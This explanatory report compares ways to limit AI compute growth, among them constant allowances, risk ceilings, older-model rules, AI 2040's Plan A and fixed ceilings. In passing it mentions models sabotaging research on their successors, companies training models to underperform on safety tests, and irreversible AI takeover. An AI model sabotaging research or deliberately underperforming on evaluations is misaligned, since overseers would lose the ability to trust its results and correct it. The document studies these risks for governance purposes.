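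One of those rules would require each company to devote at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish almost all their code and results from the safety share. An auditor would not need to decide whether work was really about safety, because a company that advanced capability with this share would be using its own computing power to help its competitors. In its modelling, the project assumes that this safety research advances capability as much as using another 5% of computing power for capability would.

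The project objects that constant shares would gain most of their time at low levels of ability, and the equation for automated research shows why. A smaller share reduces experiments and the chips that run AI researchers by the same factor, so algorithms improve more slowly by a constant factor at every level of ability. If progress is accelerating, the early stages are the longest, so multiplying the length of every stage by the same number adds most of the time there. A fixed share of a growing total also keeps growing. If total computing power grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, a company whose research share falls tenfold regains its old amount of research compute in 17 months.

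An alternative rule would let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow research only a little when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as the newest one, but much more when progress is fast and the older model is far behind.

Suppose there are five stages, each needing 12 months of work at today's pace, and each completed stage produces a model that doubles the pace once researchers can use it. The table compares the nine-month rule with a constant share chosen to take the same total time. All the figures are invented.

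| Stage | Months at full speed | Months with a constant share | Months with the nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 36 | 36 |

Both rules add about 13 months. The constant share adds more than half of that in the first stage. The nine-month rule adds no time in the first stage but makes the last stage four times as long as it would be at full speed. In the project's own, much more detailed model, a growth allowance also leads to faster progress at low levels of ability and slower progress at high ones than compute shares do.

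The nine-month rule would also let the public use a new model before the company's own researchers could, and it would delay the point at which models could sabotage the research that produces their successors. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept the rule because they would expect it to change little. To enforce it, auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research. The project still thinks that, at the highest levels of ability, both this rule and a constant share would slow progress less than it would like.

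### A ceiling of 1% a month

The project's preferred option, if governments have time to prepare, is a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the limit. A company could comply by slowing down, withdrawing a misaligned model, or using algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. The last two would not help it comply with a compute limit.

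The project's example of a limit is a 1% existential risk per month. It supposes that, at full speed, 18 months would pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover in that time at 75%, and supposes that a risk limit could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three leading companies there are 54 company-months. If each carries the same independent risk p, then

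(1 − p)^54 = 0.6,

which gives p ≈ 0.94%, or roughly 1% a month for each company. The same calculation for a 75% total gives about 2.5%. The project would set the actual ceiling above the 1% average, because the early months would probably carry less risk than the later ones.

The calculation uses the 18 months the transition would take at full speed, but a limit would presumably make it last longer. If it took an extra year, which is roughly the most the project thinks the US could gain on its own, a steady risk of 1% a month from each of three companies would add up to about 60%. Staying at 40% would require a monthly limit nearer 0.6%. The government would also need to limit the total, because a slower transition can otherwise carry more risk than it meant to allow.

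The project calls a 1% risk enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread over a month is about 14,000 times that per hour, and the outcome would be much worse. Still, the project thinks that keeping the risk as low as 1% might be very hard when models are changing so fast.

It also lists several ways a risk ceiling could fail. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk might also give companies little reason to invest in long-term safety research. Compute limits are easier to check, and they apply equally to every company. These are good reasons to start with the cruder rule, even if a well-run risk ceiling would be better.

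The project's members are confident that strict pacing should start by about the time AI can fully automate coding, but they disagree about whether to start now. Earlier limits would mostly delay automated coding and add less time to the more dangerous period after it. But they would give regulators practice, so the members agree on trying out moderate limits immediately.

### What AI 2040's "Plan A" caps

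AI 2040, published in July 2026, is the AI Futures Project's recommended international plan, written as a year-by-year story. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the project's introduction. Accounts of the plan mention several limits on growth, which apply to different things.

The main limit is on what models can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together at the same rate until they pause in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant humans. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the agreement begins with both countries declaring their computing infrastructure and stopping all new training runs while they negotiate. They then settle the details by bargaining. According to the plan, as quoted in *Total research transparency would be nice*, countries let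 each other see all AI research and may agree to ban what they don't like.

The plan also caps industrial production. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, quotes a limit of "only" fourfold annual growth in the total production of robots and computing hardware. That is 0.6 OOMs a year, three times Nardo's allowance and not far below the current growth of the largest training runs. The limit applies to the countries' total output, so a company could still grow its largest run faster by giving it a greater share of its chips.

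Rodriguez and Cox mention countries using tradable compute permits to cap growth at one doubling a year, which is lower than the fourfold limit on production. They give this figure alongside a forecast of 85% economic growth, so the cap probably applies to the economy and doesn't contradict the fourfold limit.

One set of numbers looks like a tightening allowance. Forethought quotes a supplement to the plan in which the world's stock of computing power grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Forethought calculates that the stock would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. These figures describe how many chips exist in the story, not a limit on the size of a training run.

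Plan A therefore lets hardware grow a great deal but restrains software. Forethought describes software progress as paused, but *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* assumes that algorithms and data still supply half of the progress. It argues that governments can locate and guard chips, whereas new algorithms leak, and that spare computing power helps developers bear the safety tax. Forethought leans towards holding hardware fixed and letting software improve slowly, because a large stock of chips would make a renewed race much faster if the agreement collapsed.

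Plan A tightens most sharply at its pause, when capability almost stops rising while the existing models work on alignment. In the scenario, this work succeeds by 2040, but Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could otherwise continue indefinitely. In the formula's terms, growth resumes when q is low enough, however long that takes. *Plan A by AI 2040* likewise expects the pace to change as people learn how hard alignment is. A schedule of compute multiples fixed in 2030 could not adjust to what they learn.

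## The case for keeping the allowance constant

The tightening rules did well on the steeper invented curve partly because its threshold was known. In practice, nobody knows where the threshold is, and a constant allowance has other advantages that the curve does not reflect.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Suppose that ten times today's compute is only the best guess for the threshold, and that its true position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. There is then about a two-in-three chance that it lies between today's compute and 100 times as much. The expected slope of the risk curve at x is the average over every possible position μ, weighted by its probability density p(μ):

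E[R′(x)] = ∫ R′(x | μ) × p(μ) dμ.

Each possible curve is as steep as before, but its steepest point is at a different level of compute, so averaging the curves lowers the peak slope. The expected slope falls from 1.0 to about 0.36 per order of magnitude (OOM) at the best guess for the steepest point, and rises from 0.07 to 0.24 at today's compute.

| Standard deviation of the threshold's position | Expected slope today | Expected slope at the best guess | Even-risk growth today | Even-risk growth at the best guess |
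|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 OOMs | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.36 OOMs a year | 0.10 OOMs a year |
| 0.5 OOMs | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.46 OOMs a year | 0.14 OOMs a year |
| 1 OOM | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 OOMs a year | 0.18 OOMs a year |

The last two columns give the growth that would spread the added risk evenly over the ten years it takes to reach 100 times today's compute. In the bottom row, that growth hardly differs from a constant 0.2. The constant allowance would add between 5 and 7 points of expected risk each year, while an even spread would add 6.4. When the threshold's position was certain, the constant allowance added between 2 and 19 points a year.

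If evaluators can halve the standard deviation, as in the middle row, the expected slope at the best guess is again more than three times today's, which restores the case for tightening. A rule triggered by test results also doesn't require anyone to locate the threshold years ahead, as long as the tests can detect it from nearby. Uncertainty is therefore a good argument against a schedule that fixes its slow years in advance, but a weaker one against a rule of this kind.

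The uncertainty raises the expected risk at today's compute from 1.8% to 18%, because models may already have passed the threshold. This is a reason to want less growth now, whether or not the allowance changes later.

### Many thresholds instead of one

Frontier models approach several thresholds at once, and a sum of steep curves can be almost straight. Suppose five dangers each account for a fifth of the total harm, with thresholds at 1, 3, 10, 32 and 100 times today's compute. If each follows the steeper invented curve, the slope of their sum is 30% of the total harm per OOM today and stays between 38% and 40% from 3 to 32 times today's compute, because as one danger levels off, the next is climbing. Growth of 0.2 OOMs a year would add between 6.5% and 8% of the total harm every year, and a regulator who tightened the allowance for any one threshold would gain little.

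This argument holds only if the thresholds are spread out. They may cluster, because different dangers draw on the same general abilities. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, did better than earlier models on both the simulated network attack and the virology test. If three of the five thresholds lay at ten times today's compute and the other two at 1 and 100 times, the slope would be 24% today and 63% at the cluster. A single danger that accounted for most of the harm would have much the same effect, even if the thresholds for the others were evenly spread.

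Even if AI gains several dangerous abilities at once, the harms may come at different times, since practical barriers may delay harm in biology long after it has begun in cyber offence. But automated AI research would bring all the other thresholds closer in time. The many-thresholds argument is therefore most convincing for misuse and least convincing if AI begins to speed up its own development.

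### Compute overhang and "dry tinder"

Compute overhang is existing computing power that a limit prevents developers from using for training. If the limit fails, developers can use it all at once. A rule that tightens for several years gives the overhang more time to grow before models reach any given level.

In July 2026, Forethought made this argument against AI 2040's Plan A, comparing the held-back compute to dry tinder piled up inside a city with a fire at its gates. Each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. If a breakdown came in 2033, after compute had grown 100-fold, an explosion that would have taken a year would be 25 (5²) times faster and take two weeks. By 2040, after another 100-fold increase, it would be roughly 600 (5⁴) times faster and take less than a day.

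Banned algorithms would also accumulate unused, and a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. A growing number of companies and countries would own enough chips to start their own intelligence explosion, and anyone who suspected a rival of preparing one would be tempted to start one first.

The speeds are probably too high. A reader replying to Forethought pointed out that more chips don't shorten an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. Compressing a year into a day would require getting around nearly every such delay at once. The multiplier also has to hold over four orders of magnitude of compute that nobody has ever had. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments little time to react.

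How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster could hardly increase the risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the overhang could raise the risk greatly.

Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The US would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. Forethought sees three weaknesses. Inspectors might take days to detect cheating, which could be too long. The cheating country might defend its data centres, or copy out its models before losing them. And the other country might decide not to act, because it would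 lose its own data centres too. To stop the cheating country from rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, but this requires the trustworthy AI that the slowdown is supposed to give people time to develop.

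Forethought leans towards the alternative of holding hardware fixed while software improves slowly, which would be easier to reverse. Governments could change course later by building more chips, whereas going the other way would mean destroying valuable ones. The drawback is that plentiful compute lets developers use large models that reason in readable text, while software progress may favour smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. One reader of Forethought objected that software progress is much less predictable than hardware progress and harder to govern. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan preferred to restrict the supply of chips and tolerate slower algorithmic progress, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

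An overhang also leaves less time to respond to cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that freeze their capabilities while their compute doubles every six months. One is six months behind. If it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap would be the same. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the agreement. That point would come after 10.9 months if compute doubled every three months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much.

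This favours a constant allowance over a tightening one only slightly if chips keep multiplying quickly. With computing power growing at 0.7 OOMs a year, an allowance of 0.2 widens the gap by 0.5 OOMs a year and an allowance of 0.1 widens it by 0.6, so most of the overhang comes from having a tight limit at all. The argument is stronger if chip supply slows. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* wanted the limit to grow slightly faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, so that the gap would gradually close. If computing power grew at that rate, which is 0.15 OOMs a year, an allowance of 0.2 would shrink the gap and one of 0.1 would widen it.

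### Rivals outside the rule

A limit constrains only those who comply with it, and a limit that tightens constrains them most near a threshold, where a lead may matter most. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among companies, each of which would lose too much by slowing down alone.

Gan's model quantifies this objection. In the model, the leading country follows one of several rules while a rival six months behind develops AI at full speed. It covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts.

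| The leading country's rule | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Constant 2.5% of compute for capability research, usual safety share | 57% | 83% |
| Constant 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
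| One 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

Without a rival, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65% under the risk ceiling and to 68% under the rule on older models. With a rival racing, both policies raise the total chance of a catastrophe, because they slow the leader late, when models are most capable. The rival's equally capable but less carefully developed models then have longer to do damage. Constant shares spread the delay over the whole period.

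Gan built the scenario behind these figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements and further assumptions, and the ranking depends on one of those assumptions. The middle column is based on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends once either finishes. If the danger from the rival continues until it finishes too, the late-slowing rules no longer raise the risk, although the constant shares still do better. Gan's constant rules also fix shares of a growing total, so they resemble a growth allowance only in applying the same restriction throughout. The success of the 5% rule can't be credited to even pacing alone, since that rule also quintuples safety research.

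A leader under a low constant allowance loses its lead almost as quickly as one under a tightening allowance. When compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, a six-month lead is 0.35 OOMs of compute. If the rival keeps that pace and the leader grows at 0.2 OOMs a year, the lead disappears in about eight months. If the leader's allowance tightens to 0.1, it disappears in seven. The rivalry argument therefore counts mainly against any strict limit that doesn't cover the rival.

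Both periods would be longer in practice, because a follower learns from the leader. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. It adds that American companies' security is so poor that if they raced ahead, China could obtain the results.

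The objection is much weaker if the rival joins the agreement. In Gan's model, a 24-month pause by both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger, but the chance is still 79% if both go on to finish.

### Counting compute and judging risk

A more direct argument for a constant allowance is that it is easier to enforce. An inspector can count chips and the hours they ran, but has to estimate how dangerous a model is. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), regulators enforcing a rule that fixes how companies divide their compute must observe how companies use it, while regulators enforcing a risk ceiling must observe the hazard itself.

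Companies could manipulate estimates by training their models to underperform on the tests that determine next year's allowance, or by pressing assessors for lower numbers. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by fine-tuning models on the tested tasks and using AI to review how companies trained them. It is more worried about corruption. If the allowance rests entirely on an assessor's judgement, nobody can prove that the judgement was biased, whereas a breach of a compute limit leaves a record that others can check, even if the company bribes officials to ignore it.

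Test-based rules can also change what companies build. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposed limiting the yearly rise in a basket of benchmark scores rather than in compute, but later realised that companies would then branch out into areas the basket didn't cover. Nardo liked the idea but guessed it would be best to limit compute directly and use the basket to adjust the limit.

Counting compute also takes some judgement. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the total for a fine-tuned model include the original model's training compute. The total for a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's output, would include the larger model's training compute. Without such rules, a company could divide one large training run into several small ones. Even an exact count is a poor guide to risk if methods have changed.

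A government can get most of the benefit of both approaches by letting tests lower the allowance but never raise it. If companies game every test, they end up with the constant allowance, which protects the public at least as well as a simple compute limit. The main remaining danger is that officials use bad test results to punish a company they dislike. Rules that apply the same cut to every company would make this harder.

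Under a constant allowance, everyone also knows in advance how large training runs may be, but not how safe they will be, because that depends on how much protection safety research produces. A risk ceiling limits the risk but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government has to choose whether the risk or the delay will be unpredictable.

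### Promises to slow down later

A tightening rule postpones its most burdensome limits. A constant allowance of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year and one of 0.2 that drops to 0.1 after five years would both let training compute grow to 32 times today's level in ten years. If a later government cancels the cut, the second would let it grow to 100 times.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why pacing that waits for fully automated coding might never happen. The government could change its mind, or AI could pass a more dangerous milestone while people were still arguing about whether it had reached the first. Early limits also give regulators practice and set a precedent for stricter ones.

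Gan adds a reason that has nothing to do with broken promises. In the model, a short pause changes the total hazard still ahead by

v = m × A − w

for each month it lasts, where v is the hazard saved. Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard that remains on the path ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, so A is largest at the start. It is then worth 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a month's pause saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 16 of an 18-month transition, so little hazard lies ahead, and the current model is so dangerous, that pausing with the usual amount of safety research makes things worse.

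The result can reverse, for example if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the transition and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies. In that case, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is after nine months, though waiting improves the outcome by only about three percentage points.

This doesn't clearly favour slowing down today. Gan's model starts when AI has already automated machine learning engineering, so "early" in the model means early in the dangerous period. That supports a rule that tightens before the threshold at least as well as one that never tightens. The AI Futures Project's objection also still applies, since limits that start earlier mainly delay automated coding.

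A constant limit is also a promise that governments would have to keep every year, including the years when new models were most valuable and companies most wanted to exceed it. The credibility argument therefore supports starting early more than it supports keeping the allowance constant. A government could start with a modest allowance now and write the later cut into the same law, so that a future government would have to repeal the cut openly.

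### A lower constant allowance

A government could set a lower allowance from the beginning instead of tightening it at the right moment. The simple trigger, which cuts the allowance from 0.2 to 0.1 OOMs a year between 4 and 25 times today's compute, takes 14 years to reach 100 times. A constant allowance of 0.143 OOMs a year takes just as long. On the steeper invented curve, the worst year under the constant allowance adds about 14 points of risk, compared with 10 under the trigger.

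But the trigger does better only if it is in the right place. If the threshold were at twice today's compute, models would cross it before the cut, and the worst year would add almost 20 points. The lower constant allowance never adds more than about 14, wherever the threshold is. It slows growth in the early years, so compute takes about four years instead of three to reach four times today's level.

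A low constant allowance is better when evaluators can't locate the threshold to within about half an order of magnitude, when companies can game the tests, or when a later cut would be politically fragile. Tightening the allowance later is better when tests give reliable warning and the threshold is far enough away that growth before reaching it is fairly safe.

With a rival outside the agreement, the allowance can also be too low. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the best constant share of compute for capability research at 2.5%, with the usual safety research. Cutting the share to 0.85%, the lowest that keeps the lead, raises the chance of catastrophe from 57% to 72%, because the transition lasts longer and the rival's models are dangerous throughout.

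### A fixed ceiling

A fixed ceiling stops the largest training runs from growing beyond a set size. The idea is about as old as Nardo's target. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how governments could enforce such a limit through chip supply chains, licences and the hardware itself.

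Proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. *Keep the Future Human* gives 10^27 FLOP as an example of a training limit, with a separate limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. That training limit is twice the compute used to train Grok 4, and Nardo's schedule would reach it in 2037. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the level in Nardo's schedule for 2022. It would monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP, and 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips could complete a run of that size in about a week. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, because people will keep using models whose weights are already public.

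A ceiling protects people only if it is below the threshold. If the threshold is estimated at ten times today's compute, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a ceiling at today's level has a 16% chance of being too high, and a ceiling at a tenth of today's level has a 2% chance.

Better algorithms could still push models past the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow tenfold in about 22 months without any increase in training compute. For this reason, MIRI's draft also restricts research on algorithms and allows its monitors to adjust the limits. A growth allowance has the same weakness, but fixing it matters more for a ceiling, which is meant to stop progress rather than slow it.

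In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build the means to halt frontier development, then halt it until researchers have justified confidence that it can resume safely. They accept that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and might have to last decades, and that it is not a complete strategy. The AI Futures Project takes the option seriously but does not recommend it, because its members expect a full shutdown to be unstable and hard to win support for, as Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

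A fixed ceiling is better than tightening if crossing the threshold even slowly would cause irreversible harm, if safety researchers can make progress with existing models, and if governments can restrain chips and algorithms for as long as that research takes. Tightening is better if safety research needs stronger models, or if the ceiling would probably collapse after a few years and leave a large overhang. Governments might also switch from one to the other. MIRI's Nate Soares, who favours a shutdown and doubts that Plan A would work as written, thinks that attempting it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.
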